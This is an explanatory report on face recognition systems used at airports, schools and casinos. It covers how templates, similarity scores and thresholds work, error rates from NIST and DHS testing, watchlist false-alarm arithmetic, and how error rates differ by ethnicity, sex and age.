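# Face identification at airports, schools and casinos: security benefits, errors and surveillance

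## How face recognition systems work

Face recognition software compares images of faces to judge whether they show the same person. Airports use it to check travellers against their passports and to board them onto aircraft. Some schools use it to register pupils or to watch for people who should not be on the site, and casinos use it to spot gamblers they have barred. Supporters value it for security and speed, while critics object to its mistakes and to the routine scanning of people who are not suspected of anything. These uses rely on much the same software, so how they affect the person being scanned depends mostly on whose photos the venue has on file and what its staff do with the result.

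In the mid-1960s Woodrow Bledsoe and colleagues at the company Panoramic Research built a face recognition system in which a person marked the landmarks of each face by hand and a computer compared 20 distances between them. The current generation of systems dates from 2014, when researchers at Facebook trained a deep neural network (a many-layered program that learns from examples) on some 800 to 1,200 photos of each of 4,030 people. Over the next decade suppliers largely replaced their hand-designed methods with deep neural networks, according to *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a review by the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States.

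### From the camera to the result

Suppose a camera at a casino door records an image of a man walking in. Engineers call this image the probe, and much of the system's accuracy depends on how it is captured. Patrick Grother's talk *Face Recognition* (2026), on the tests that he and his colleagues run at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a "capture envelope", the limits on head angle, lighting, blur, resolution and covering of the face within which recognition can be expected to work. A passport gate can keep a traveller inside the envelope because the traveller stops, faces the lens and can try again, whereas the casino visitor may be looking at his phone as he passes the camera.

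Next a detector finds the face in the picture, straightens it, crops it and shrinks it. The image that goes into the neural network is often 112 by 112 pixels and seldom more than 256 by 256, whereas a phone camera takes pictures of about 3,000 by 4,000. Shrinking removes skin pores and single hairs, along with many of the small scars and moles that a human examiner would use to tell twins apart. If the face fills only a tiny patch of the frame, the software has to enlarge it, which can also cause errors. Grother shows a face of 32 by 24 pixels getting a high score against a photo of somebody else.

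The network then converts the small image into a template, a list of numbers that represents the face in every later step. *City Sentinel* (2026), a published design for a camera surveillance system, uses templates of 512 numbers, which take up about 2 kilobytes each. Nobody chooses what the individual numbers mean, and they do not correspond to simple features such as the width of a nose. Developers train the network on photos of tens of thousands to tens of millions of people, until pictures of one person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. A template is still personal data. The National Academies warn that software can, with some difficulty, turn one back into an image that somewhat resembles the original face.

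After that comes the comparison, which is simple arithmetic. The system already holds a template for each person on file, and it measures how close the visitor's template lies to each of them. City Sentinel uses a standard measure called cosine similarity:

S = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The similarity score S compares the visitor's template, x, with a stored template, y. Each template can be pictured as an arrow in a 512-dimensional space, and S depends only on the angle between the two arrows. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Two photos of the same face always differ a little in light, expression or camera noise, so a face system can only measure how similar two templates are, whereas a password check can require an exact match.

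Finally, the system compares the score with a threshold and reports a match if the score is at or above it. City Sentinel's developers chose a threshold of 0.35 by experiment. This does not mean 35 percent, because a similarity score is not the probability that two faces match, and each supplier has its own scale. Grother gives the example of two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm that the French company Idemia submitted in 2024 gave the pair a score of 6,803.72, and one from the American company Paravision in 2025 gave 0.4118. Both were strong matches, at levels that photos of two different people reach less than once in two million comparisons. A 2014 algorithm from the Japanese company NEC gave the pair 0.562, which is higher than Paravision's score but was a failed match.

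The next step depends on how much of the decision the venue automates. Grother separates "lights out" identification, in which the system acts on any score above the threshold, from investigation, in which it returns a ranked list of candidates for a person to review. The United Kingdom's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) describes the two settings that usually control a search: how many top candidates to return, and the minimum score a candidate needs to appear. With the threshold at zero, a search always returns somebody, even when the right person is not on file. A guard then sees the faces most like the visitor's, but a face's presence on the list is weak evidence that it belongs to the visitor.

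### The threshold and the four error rates

The system can mistakenly match two different people, or it can fail to match two photos of the same person. Raising the threshold for a match makes false matches rarer and misses more common, and lowering it does the opposite. Only better software or better photos can reduce both kinds of error.

Each of the two errors has one name when the system compares a face with a single photo and another when it searches through many, so there are four error rates. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) defines them as follows.

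| Rate | What testers run | What they count |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate (FMR) | One-to-one comparisons of photos of different people | The share that score at or above the threshold |
| False non-match rate (FNMR) | One-to-one comparisons of two photos of the same person | The share that score below the threshold |
| False positive identification rate (FPIR), or false alarm rate | Searches for people who are not among the stored faces | The share that return anyone at or above the threshold |
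| False negative identification rate (FNIR), or miss rate | Searches for people who are among the stored faces | The share that fail to return the right person at or above the threshold |

Testers who estimate the false match rate (FMR) should compare photos of different people of similar age, sex and ethnicity. Otherwise the test is too easy, because an impostor is unlikely to use the passport of someone who looks nothing like them.

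Searching is harder than one-to-one checking because every stored face is another chance to be wrong. If each comparison with a stranger carried the same small risk of a false match, independently of the others, then a search of N stored faces would go wrong with probability

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

At a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 100,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, a search of the 200 passengers booked on a flight would produce a false alarm for about 0.2 percent of people who are not among them. The rate would be about 1 percent with 1,000 pupils on file and about 9.5 percent with 10,000 barred gamblers. Real systems do not follow this calculation exactly, because the result also depends on who is in the collection. A probe image is more likely to match someone of the same sex, age group and ethnic origin. Still, false alarms become more common as the list grows, and an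 operator has to raise the threshold, and accept more misses, to keep the false alarm rate the same.

The system's owner sets the threshold as a matter of policy, according to Grother. According to NIST, owners usually aim for a particular false alarm rate, sometimes for security and sometimes just to limit how many cases reach human reviewers. A system normally applies one threshold to everyone, although error rates at that threshold can differ between demographic groups.

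The owner also has to set the threshold before seeing any of the faces it will apply to, which causes trouble if image quality later drops. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, tested the effect with police-style mugshots of Black men. They set a threshold using good photos and kept it while degrading the probe images with blur and low resolution. As quality fell, the system came to recognise fewer than 2 percent of the people on file as being on file, but it still correctly rejected nearly everyone who was not. An operator could easily mistake this for success, because the system would raise few alarms and give no sign of the people it missed. The test used one family of algorithms and artificially degraded images, so the 2 percent figure does not carry over to any particular casino or school, but the mechanism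 does, because scores shift with image quality while the threshold stays fixed.

### Checking one person, searching expected people, searching a watchlist

The simplest use is verification, also called one-to-one comparison. A traveller puts a passport on the reader at an airport gate, and the system compares the live face only with the photo in that passport. A false match lets through someone travelling on another person's passport. A false non-match sends the rightful holder to an officer's desk, which is usually no more than a nuisance.

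Identification, or one-to-many search, compares the live face with a set of stored faces, called a gallery. Sometimes the gallery consists of people whom the venue expects to see. An airline may search the faces of passengers booked on a flight as they board, and a school may search its own pupils to take the register. Nearly everyone who approaches the camera should then be in the gallery, and the system has to pick out the right entry. At a school, a false match records one pupil as another, so an absent child may appear present or a meal may go on the wrong account. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) does not measure this mistake, because it counts only searches for people who are not in the gallery. A school that asks a supplier only for that rate will not learn how often the system confuses its pupils. At a boarding gate, according to NIST, a stowaway could match a passenger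 and fly without a ticket, or a traveller at the wrong gate could match someone there and end up in the wrong country.

A watchlist is a gallery of people the venue wants to be alerted to, such as gamblers whom a casino has barred. Hardly any of the people who walk past the camera on a given day are on it, and any alert for the others is false. Security staff may stop, question or turn away a visitor who only resembles someone on the list, while a missed match lets a barred gambler in unnoticed. Watchlist search tends to combine the worst conditions: unposed images, people who have not presented themselves for a check, and a crowd made up almost entirely of people who should not match. Casinos also keep lists of customers they want to welcome, and an error there can benefit the visitor. NIST gives the example of someone who receives free hospitality after a system mistakes them for a high-roller.

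### What suppliers sell alongside it

Several other products use the same cameras as face recognition and are often marketed with it. Face detection only establishes that a face is present, which is enough to count people passing through a door. Face analysis estimates traits such as age, sex or emotional state without identifying the person. An age-estimation camera could flag a visitor who looks too young to gamble even if no list includes that visitor's photo. Weapon detection looks for the shape of a gun in the image and doesn't need a face. City Sentinel combines face recognition with the detection of other threats.

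Companies, agencies and lawmakers use the term "facial recognition" inconsistently, which makes it harder to work out what a venue has bought. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) reports that companies sometimes market analysis tools as facial recognition even when the tools match no identities, and that some identity systems also estimate age, gender or emotion. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, calls its one-to-one checks "facial comparison technology". One bill before Congress would define facial recognition broadly enough to include software that infers emotions, while another limits it to establishing identity. In 2023, NIST split its testing programme into one track for recognition and another for analysis. A good result in one track is not evidence of a good result in the other, since software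 that matches passports well may still be poor at estimating age. Evidence that a school's gun detector works is also not evidence that its face matching does.

### Who runs the systems

At airports, government agencies run the checks at borders and security lanes; in the United States these are Customs and Border Protection and the TSA. Airlines and airport companies use face matching at bag drops and boarding gates, sometimes through a government service. The Congressional Research Service describes one such service, the Traveler Verification Service, as a partnership between federal agencies, airlines, airports and others. In schools, the decision usually rests with the school district, local authority or individual school. Casino operators generally run their own systems from their existing surveillance rooms. Most of these bodies buy the software from specialists such as Idemia and NEC,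 or from a security company that has built a specialist's algorithm into its own product. The developer trains the network in its own laboratory and, as the National Academies point out, rarely uses images from the place where the system will run. The venue chooses the cameras, decides whose photos go into the gallery, and either sets the threshold or keeps the software's default.

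## How often a match is wrong

On good photos, the best face recognition software now makes very few mistakes, and it is still improving. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), the division of Idemia that sells to governments, announced that its algorithm had come first in most parts of NIST's latest test of one-to-many search, including searches of police mugshots against a gallery of 12 million people. It also reported over 40 percent fewer errors on visa and border photos than its 2025 entry made. The announcement gives no error rates, so the drop could be from ten mistakes per thousand searches to six, or from one to 0.6.

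A casino manager would want to know how likely an alert is to be right. That depends on the software's error rates, how many faces are on file, how many of those people walk in, and how good the camera's pictures are.

### How NIST tests the software

NIST runs an ongoing evaluation of face recognition algorithms, formerly called the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) and now the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). Developers submit prototypes from their research laboratories, and NIST runs them on its own collections of photos. These prototypes may differ from the versions that venues buy. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) reports a test of one-to-many search that used a main set of 26.6 million reasonably well-controlled photos of 12.3 million people.

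NIST publishes two kinds of accuracy score for one-to-many search. One measures how often the right person ranks first, however low the similarity score, and NIST considers it suitable for investigations. The other counts a match only if its similarity score is above a high threshold, which suits automated uses such as aircraft boarding. The second kind is harder to do well on, and it is more relevant to a casino that wants an alarm to sound only for a real match.

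Accuracy varies widely between suppliers. In NIST's one-to-one results of 23 January 2026, a new algorithm from the identity company Entrust ranked 178th at matching visa photos with border photos, up from 289th for its predecessor, according to Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE*. NIST tested both, so a seller can truthfully advertise NIST testing whatever its algorithm's rank.

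A May 2025 staff report from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal agency that reviews counter-terrorism programmes, gives error rates for the companies that supply US airport checkpoints. In one-to-one checks, the false non-match rate (FNMR) was 0.18 to 0.77 percent, so the software would wrongly reject 18 to 77 of every 10,000 travellers using their own passports. The false match rate (FMR) was 0.0001 to 0.001 percent, so a person using someone else's passport would get through between once in a million attempts and once in 100,000. In one-to-many searches, the miss rate (FNIR) was 0.07 to 4.4 percent at a false alarm rate (FPIR) of 0.3 percent. These figures don't account for the queue, the lighting at the checkpoint or the officer who deals with a rejected traveller.

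### The simulated flights

NIST has also tested face recognition as a replacement for boarding passes. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7* (Grother, Hom and colleagues, 2021) simulated 567 flights, each with a gallery of 420 people whose travel documents came from the same part of the world. The gallery photos came from those people's earlier arrivals in the United States. The researchers searched the galleries with 132,931 photos of travellers leaving the country in 2018 and early 2019. They set each algorithm's threshold so that about one in 3,333 people who did not belong on a flight would match one of its passengers. They repeated the test with a gallery of 42,000 people to represent a central security checkpoint that serves many flights.

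The table gives the percentage of travellers whom six of the 29 algorithms failed to match.

| Developer and date of submission | 420 people, about six photos each | 420 people, one photo each | 42,000 people, one photo each |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionLabs, February 2021 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Idemia, March 2021 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| CloudWalk, February 2021 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| NEC, October 2018 | 0.99 | 1.29 | 1.78 |
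| Idemia, June 2018 | 4.96 | 8.13 | 17.81 |
| NEC, June 2018 | 15.41 | 18.85 | 91.97 |

The choice of algorithm mattered more than anything else in the test. NEC entered two algorithms four months apart, and with one photo of each passenger, the earlier one missed almost 15 times as many passengers as the later one. VisionLabs' algorithm boarded 428 of the 567 flights without missing anyone when it had one photo of each passenger, and 545 when it had about six. Extra photos helped every algorithm, presumably because the software is more likely to find one with a similar pose and lighting.

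The larger gallery held 100 times as many people, but miss rates were often only about three times higher, and the best stayed below 1 percent. Newer software may have narrowed the gap further. In 2025, the oversight board's staff cited miss rates of 0.18 percent with 420 people on file and 0.32 percent with 42,000. No algorithm in the 2021 table had a miss rate as low as 0.32 percent with the larger gallery.

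A 2007 US law specifies that 97 percent of travellers' departures should be verified, and almost all of the tested algorithms would meet that figure if airports got the same results, which they might not. Grother and colleagues could not replay real flights because they had no record of which camera took each photo, or where and when, and they were unsure how well their photos represented the pairs that airports compare. Some travellers, such as first-time visitors, may have no earlier photo on file, so no algorithm can match them. However, a passenger who fails the first time can usually try again. NIST had planned a more realistic test in 2019 using the government's own images and algorithm, but it did not take place, partly because of the COVID pandemic.

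### How false alarms grow with the gallery

The simulated flights kept the false alarm rate (FPIR) fixed and let the misses vary. If a venue instead keeps its threshold fixed while adding people to its list, false alarms will rise according to the formula already given, FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N.

The term (1 − FMR)^N is the probability that all N comparisons with an unlisted visitor come out as non-matches, and subtracting it from 1 leaves the probability of at least one false match. When N × FMR is much smaller than 1, two false matches in the same search hardly ever happen, so the small risks from the separate comparisons simply add up:

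FPIR ≈ N × FMR

With 500 people on file and a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, the exact formula and this shortcut both give one false alarm per 2,000 searches. With 20,000 people and an FMR of one in 100,000, the shortcut gives a 20 percent chance of a false alarm per search, and the exact formula gives 18 percent. The shortcut is usually close enough for watchlists the size a casino or school might keep, so a list ten times longer produces about ten times as many false alarms.

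The same arithmetic explains the extra misses with the larger gallery in the flight test. To hold false alarms at one in 3,333 with 420 people on file, a system that follows the formula needs a false match rate (FMR) of about one in 1.4 million. With 42,000 people, it needs about one in 140 million. The lower rate requires a higher threshold, which causes more misses.

Some algorithms don't follow the formula because they don't compare the new face with each stored face separately. Some developers adjust each score according to how the face scored against everyone else on file, so the result depends on the whole gallery. Others arrange the gallery in advance into an index or a network of similar faces and search only part of it, which is faster. NIST found that with some algorithms the false alarm rate (FPIR) stays roughly constant as the gallery grows. That is an advantage for a venue with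 a long list, but it also means that nobody can predict such a system's false alarms from its one-to-one results. NIST advises testing searches separately.

The formula also assumes that everyone has the same chance of a false match, but the chance differs between groups of people, sometimes by a large factor.

### Two illustrative watchlists

NIST gives the example of a casino with 500 known cheats on file, software with a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, and 10,000 visitors a day. Each search has a one in 2,000 chance of a false alarm, so staff should expect about five false alarms a day. They would then have to work out whether each flagged visitor really is the cheat, for example by taking more photos, comparing the faces themselves, or looking at the visitor's car and companions.

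The example does not include any actual cheats, and a guard who receives an alert needs to know how the false alarms compare in number with the true ones. Let E be the number of people who enter, L the number of them who are on the list, and H the hit rate, meaning the share of listed people whom the system catches. Then

share of alerts that are right = (L × H) / (L × H + (E − L) × FPIR)

In this hypothetical example, a casino and a school each have a watchlist of 1,000 people and a hit rate of 90 percent. The casino admits 10,000 people a day, five of whom are on its list. The school admits 1,000 people a day, 180 days a year, and one listed person turns up during the year.

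| Venue and period | False match rate (FMR) | False alarms | Correct alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casino, one day | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 10 | 4.5 | About 31% |
| Casino, one day | 1 in 100,000 | About 100 | 4.5 | About 4% |
| School, one year | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 180 | 0.9 | About 0.5% |

At the lower false match rate (FMR), roughly one in three of the casino's alerts is correct. Staff could reasonably treat an alert as a reason to look more closely, but hardly as a reason to throw somebody out. At the higher rate, they would check about 100 innocent visitors a day to find four or five barred ones.

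The school has the same software, list length and settings as the casino in the first row, but around 199 of every 200 alerts at the school are false. The only difference is that listed people appear there less often. Staff would see about one false alarm per school day, and they might be used to dismissing alerts by the time the listed visitor arrived. There would also be a one in ten chance that the system missed the visitor.

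A better hit rate would barely help either venue. If the casino's system caught all five listed people, the share of correct alerts would rise only from 31 to 33 percent. Shortening the list would help much more. If a school kept 20 people on file instead of 1,000, perhaps only parents subject to a court order, it would have three or four false alarms a year, and about one alert in five would be correct. This suggests that schools should be wary of offers to load a large shared database into their systems, even if each entry seems worth having.

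The school's 180 false alarms would probably fall on fewer than 180 people, because a school admits much the same people every day. The calculation treats each arrival as a new person. A teacher who looks like someone on the list could set off the alarm repeatedly, while most other staff never do. The expected total is the same, but this is much worse for that teacher.

Boarding an aircraft is a far easier case because everyone at the gate may belong on the flight. The false alarm rate (FPIR) used in the simulated flights, one in 3,333, would rarely cause trouble at a gate. At a casino entrance with 10,000 daily visitors, it would produce about three false alarms a day.

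### Why surveillance video does worse than posed photos

A hit rate of 90 percent is a generous assumption for a camera above a casino door. Nearly all of the very low miss rates come from photos of people who stood still and faced the lens. The algorithms ranked differently even on the airport photos in the flight test, which were of lower quality than mugshots. NEC's October 2018 algorithm was one of the two most accurate on large mugshot searches that year and was still in the top five in 2021, but on the airport photos a 2018 Microsoft algorithm and many newer ones beat it. The most accurate algorithm on mugshots may therefore be the wrong choice for a corridor.

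NIST's tests include some harder images. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) included 200,000 side views, 3.2 million webcam images and 2.5 million pictures by photojournalists and amateurs. Grother and colleagues attributed most of the remaining errors on good portraits to long-term ageing, facial injury and poor image quality. They also found that in at least 5 percent of images the scores were too weak to separate true matches from false ones, so a human had to decide. A detective reviewing a list of candidates can still find a correct match with a weak score, but an automatic alarm will miss it because the score falls below the threshold.

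Filming people as they walk past a camera causes several problems at once. A fixed camera captures tall people's heads at a different angle from everyone else's, and a ceiling camera captures mostly foreheads. Poor light can leave a face underexposed, and a distant face covers few pixels.

Old photos on file also make people harder to recognise, because faces change. A barred gambler whose only picture is a decade old is harder to recognise than one photographed last month. In the flight test, having about six earlier photos per person cut VisionLabs' misses from 0.13 to 0.02 percent. A venue with a single old photo of each listed person doesn't get that benefit.

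NIST treats video of this kind as a separate problem. Its 2017 report, *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects*, used footage of people who were mostly unaware of the cameras, filmed in places such as a concourse, a sports arena and a passenger loading area. Casino and school cameras produce pictures much more like these than like the mugshots and visa photos used for the August 2026 rankings. Today's leading algorithms handle poor images better than those of 2017 did, but blur and low resolution can still make modern software fail, as in the experiment by Pangelinan and colleagues with degraded mugshots.

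Canmetin and colleagues have criticised NIST for testing on images that are too good compared with those in real deployments. NIST accepts that its collections cannot include every kind of bad photo, but replies that false matches already occur with good ones. Bad photos cause more misses, but they can raise or lower the number of false matches depending on the algorithm, and researchers do not yet fully understand this effect. If the illustrative casino's hit rate fell from 90 to 50 percent and its false alarms stayed at ten a day, only one alert in five would be right. Staff could easily overlook the change, because total alerts would fall only from 14 or 15 a day to 12 or 13.

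A venue can measure some of its own error rates. Suppliers often base their recommended thresholds on trials with other cameras and other faces. NIST recommends testing the system in use, including by running large batches of searches offline. A casino could put a day's entrance images through the search and have staff check every alert. With a false alarm rate (FPIR) of one in 1,000, 10,000 visitors would produce about ten false alarms, enough for a rough estimate, while the school would need two weeks of arrivals to collect as many. Misses are harder to measure because few listed people walk in. The simplest way is probably to add some volunteers to the list, using photos as old and as poor as the real ones, and have them walk past the cameras on an ordinary day.

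## Why errors fall more on some groups than others

An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. Testers call a difference in error rates by sex, age, ethnicity or skin tone a demographic differential. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page that collects the agency's results on the subject, explains missed matches and false matches separately. Missed matches depend heavily on the photography, so better cameras and lighting can narrow the gaps between groups. False matches differ between groups even when every photo is excellent.

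### Missed matches and the camera

Dark skin reflects less light, so a camera may underexpose it and lose detail in the face, while very fair skin can come out overexposed. If nobody adjusts the camera for very tall or very short people, it photographs their heads tilted up or down. Each of these faults lowers the similarity score and makes the system more likely to miss a true match.

Sirotin (2021) lists such faults from work at the Maryland Test Facility, a laboratory that tests face recognition for the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). It links skin lightness to exposure and colour balance, height to camera position, and glasses to whether the eyes are visible. Operators can address these faults by changing the lighting, moving the camera, or asking people to take their glasses off. The list gives no camera fault for age or sex. Sirotin suggested, with question marks, that training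 data might explain the differences by age, and changes in appearance over time the differences by sex. According to ID Tech Wire, Sirotin has told reporters that algorithms tend to be less accurate for people whose skin is darker or lighter than average.

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), NIST's largest study of the subject, found a pattern that fits this explanation. On US mugshots, which police take with a standard setup designed to work for all races, the software missed Black people least often. On border-crossing photos, which officers take quickly and often outside the image standards, misses were generally more common among people born in Africa and the Caribbean. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the two sets of photos showed different people and because the time between two mugshots, which also affects misses, may have differed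 by race.

### False matches and the fixed threshold

A network learns from its training photos which differences between faces matter. If few of those photos show people from a particular group, the network may distinguish members of that group poorly and give strangers from it higher similarity scores than strangers from a well-represented group. Nearly all systems apply the same match threshold to everyone, so the higher scores will lead to more false matches in the underrepresented group.

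A small difference in scores between groups can produce a large gap in false matches, because only extreme scores cross the threshold. Suppose strangers' scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread. If the threshold lies four standard deviations above group A's average, about one pair of strangers in 32,000 will cross it. If group B's scores run one standard deviation higher, about one pair in 740 will cross it, or 43 times as many. Real scores don't follow a bell curve exactly, but this is roughly why differences in false matches tend to be so much larger than differences in misses.

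If photos of the same person also score higher in group B, its members will have fewer misses. Grother and colleagues cite work by the Florida Institute of Technology that found more false matches and fewer misses for African Americans than for white people in US mugshots. A study that reported only misses would make the software seem to work better for African Americans. Many academic studies obscure the problem by comparing misses at equal false match rates. This in effect gives each group its own threshold, which hardly any real system does.

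The best evidence that training data matters comes from algorithms developed in China. Several of them had low false match rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on white faces, while most other algorithms had high rates on East Asian faces. Grother and colleagues did not train any algorithms or investigate causes directly, so the link to training data is plausible but not demonstrated.

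In one example, NIST set the threshold of an algorithm from the company Innovatrics to allow about one false match in 33,000 comparisons overall. At that threshold, the algorithm wrongly matched pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 16,000 comparisons, and pairs of Nigerian women over 65 about once in 72. At a passport gate using this algorithm and threshold, a Nigerian woman over 65 would have about a 1 in 72 chance of getting through with the passport of another Nigerian woman over 65.

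### From Gender Shades to the 2019 study

Public concern grew after Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades* in 2018. *Gender Shades* tested commercial face analysis software that guesses whether a face is male or female. According to the Security Industry Association (2020), a trade body for security suppliers, the most-cited figure from this research is that two programs got the gender of Black women wrong nearly 35 percent of the time. The association is right that this figure does not measure how often face recognition software matches the wrong person.

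Grother and colleagues measured how face recognition errors differ between groups by running 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. Miss rates often differed between groups by a factor of less than three, but false match rates often differed by factors of 10 to more than 100. On good-quality photos from immigration applications, false match rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. In US mugshots, they were highest for American Indians. Most of the algorithms produced two to five times as many false matches for women as for men.

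But the study found no detectable differences in false alarms between groups for some companies' search algorithms, including those from Idemia and NEC. NEC's entry was by many measures the most accurate that NIST had tested. These companies may have avoided the differences by adjusting scores based on the other faces on file, which is impossible in a one-to-one check. The study used no surveillance video, so it doesn't show how any of these algorithms would treat different groups at a casino entrance.

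### NIST's search experiment

NIST now publishes search results by group for newly submitted algorithms, and it updated its explanation of the method in December 2025. The gallery holds border photos of 349,746 adults in eight groups, made up of men and women from East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe. NIST searches it with 858,098 better-quality photos from application offices, including photos of people who are not in the gallery.

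The records do not include ethnicity, so NIST uses country of birth. It chose countries with little recent migration from other continents, such as Poland, Nigeria, India and Japan, and left out countries such as France and the United States. Country of birth is a rough substitute for ethnicity because a country such as Nigeria has several large ethnic groups, and the experiment has no group for Black Americans or anyone else born in the Americas.

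NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that two in every 1,000 searches for East European women who are not on file produce a false alarm. The table below shows one algorithm's results at that threshold. The rates per 1,000 searches are calculated from NIST's ratios, and the last column divides each group's rate by the number of its members on file.

| Group | People on file | False alarms per 1,000 searches | Ratio to East European women | Ratio per person on file |
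|---|---|---|---|---|
| East European women | 27,994 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| West African women | 10,675 | About 38 | About 19 | About 50 |
| East Asian women | 94,115 | About 400 | About 200 | About 60 |

With this algorithm, a search for an East Asian woman who was not on file would return somebody else about 40 percent of the time. NIST also shows a second algorithm, whose false alarm rate for the worst-affected group was no more than about three times the rate for East European women, which would make it at most about six in 1,000. A buyer who compared only their overall accuracy might not notice the difference.

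The last two columns explain part of the gap. East Asian women had ten times as many false alarms as West African women, but the gallery also held nine times as many East Asian women. Per woman on file, the two groups had about the same number of false alarms. NIST therefore warns against applying the ratios to other galleries. Its slides give a ratio of about 60 for West African women, but its counts suggest that this figure belongs to East Asian women.

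### How the list changes the result

NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* extends the search formula to cover a mixed gallery. For a visitor from group i, the false alarm rate is approximately

FPIR(i) ≈ n₁ × FMR(i,1) + n₂ × FMR(i,2) + …

where n₁ is the number of people from group 1 on file, and FMR(i,1) is the rate at which the system wrongly matches someone from group i with someone from group 1. Most false matches occur within a group, so the visitor's own group usually supplies the largest term.

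NIST gives a simplified example with 20,000 women and 80,000 men on file. The false match rate (FMR) is one in 100,000 between women, one in 10 million between men, and zero between a woman and a man. If the operator searches for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not on file, it should expect about 200 false alarms for the women and eight for the men. Women have 25 times as many false alarms, although they make up only a fifth of the people on file.

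A group whose members walk past the camera more often will also have more false alarms in total, even if each search is no more likely to produce one. Like the simpler formula, this one doesn't hold for every search algorithm.

### Two summary measures

NIST condenses each algorithm's results into two numbers that an international standard requires. The first is the worst group's error rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates (the nth root of the product of the n rates). The second is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is the average difference in rate between pairs of groups, divided by twice the average rate. A Gini coefficient of 0 means that all groups have the same rate, and one near 1 means that one group has nearly all the errors.

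Suppose three groups have 1, 10 and 100 false alarms per 10,000 searches. The geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 10 × 100, which is 10, so the worst group's rate is 10 times the geometric mean. The Gini coefficient is the average difference between pairs of groups divided by twice the average rate. The differences are 9, 90 and 99, which average 66, and the average rate is 37, so the coefficient is 66 divided by 74, or 0.89.

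A reader could easily take "10 times" to mean that the worst group has 10 times as many errors as the best, when in this example it has 100 times as many. NIST's one-to-one tables also list the ratio of worst to best. All of these measures ignore the overall level of error. Rates of 1, 10 and 100 per 10 million searches would give the same 10 and 0.89, although the errors would affect very few people.

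### Tests of airport devices

In 2023 and 2024, DHS tested the units at US airport checkpoints that compare a traveller's face with the photo on an identity document, using more than 1,600 volunteers, according to Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025). Taking the picture and matching it each worked more than 99 percent of the time. DHS found no significant variation by age, gender, race or skin tone. The check took 23 seconds on average, and every group was within a few seconds of that.

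The more detailed figures show a small gap. MeriTalk reports that matching succeeded more than 99 percent of the time for volunteers who described themselves as white and 98 percent for those who described themselves as Black. This is consistent with the finding of no significant variation, because if a group had 400 volunteers, one percentage point would be only four people, which could easily be chance. But a test of this size also can't rule out a real gap that large. If the figures held in practice, the match would fail for about 20,000 of every million Black travellers and fewer than 10,000 of every million white travellers. Most of those travellers would lose a minute or so while an officer checked the document by eye.

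A prototype that DHS tested for PreCheck, the TSA's programme of lighter screening for pre-vetted travellers, did worse. It captured a usable face only 88 to 97 percent of the time, and less often for people with darker skin. The system was failing to detect faces before taking the photo, which better matching would not have fixed, so DHS added a manual way to take the picture. Biometric Update's *DHS releases comprehensive report on use of face biometric systems* mentions minor variation by skin tone and age at the touchless portals for Global Entry, a scheme for pre-approved travellers arriving in the US.

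An earlier DHS trial suggests how much the choice of product matters. In 2020 the department tested whether 60 systems could capture and match at least 95 percent of volunteers. According to AFCEA's *DHS Testing Shows Masks Complicate Racial Picture on Facial Recognition* (2021), 32 systems met that standard for unmasked white volunteers and 22 for unmasked Black volunteers, so at least ten met it for white volunteers but not for Black ones. The racial gaps widened when volunteers wore masks, even among the better systems.

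All of these success rates concern people who presented themselves honestly. They don't measure false matches, where NIST found the larger differences.

### Children's faces

Grother and colleagues found more false matches among children than among middle-aged adults, and the most among the youngest children. The pattern held across countries, types of photo and algorithms, though its size varied. Grother notes that Apple similarly warns that the chance of a random stranger unlocking a phone with Face ID, which it puts at less than one in a million, is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13, whose features may not have fully developed.

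An earlier talk by Grother reported false alarm rates by sex and age. At a threshold that gave men aged 30 to 45 one false alarm per 1,000 searches, the rate across age groups ranged from 0.4 to more than 10 per 1,000 for men and from about seven to more than 30 per 1,000 for women. In both sexes, it was lowest in the middle of the age range.

The pupils a school has on file are all in the difficult age range and close to one another in age. The Innovatrics algorithm wrongly matched Kenyan girls and young women aged 20 or under about once in 200 comparisons. If a school had 100 such girls on file and used the same threshold, a girl of the same background who was not on file would have a 39 percent chance of matching one of them. NIST chose this threshold for one-to-one comparisons, so a school would probably need a much higher one and would have to accept more misses. NIST also found substantial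 numbers of false matches between males and females aged about 12 to 20, so a school can't assume that the software will avoid matching boys with girls.

Identical twins add to the difficulty. About 0.7 percent of people in the United States are identical twins, according to Grother, so a school of 1,000 pupils might have seven, most likely in the same building as their twin. When a traveller queues at an airport, their twin is rarely among the other people on file.

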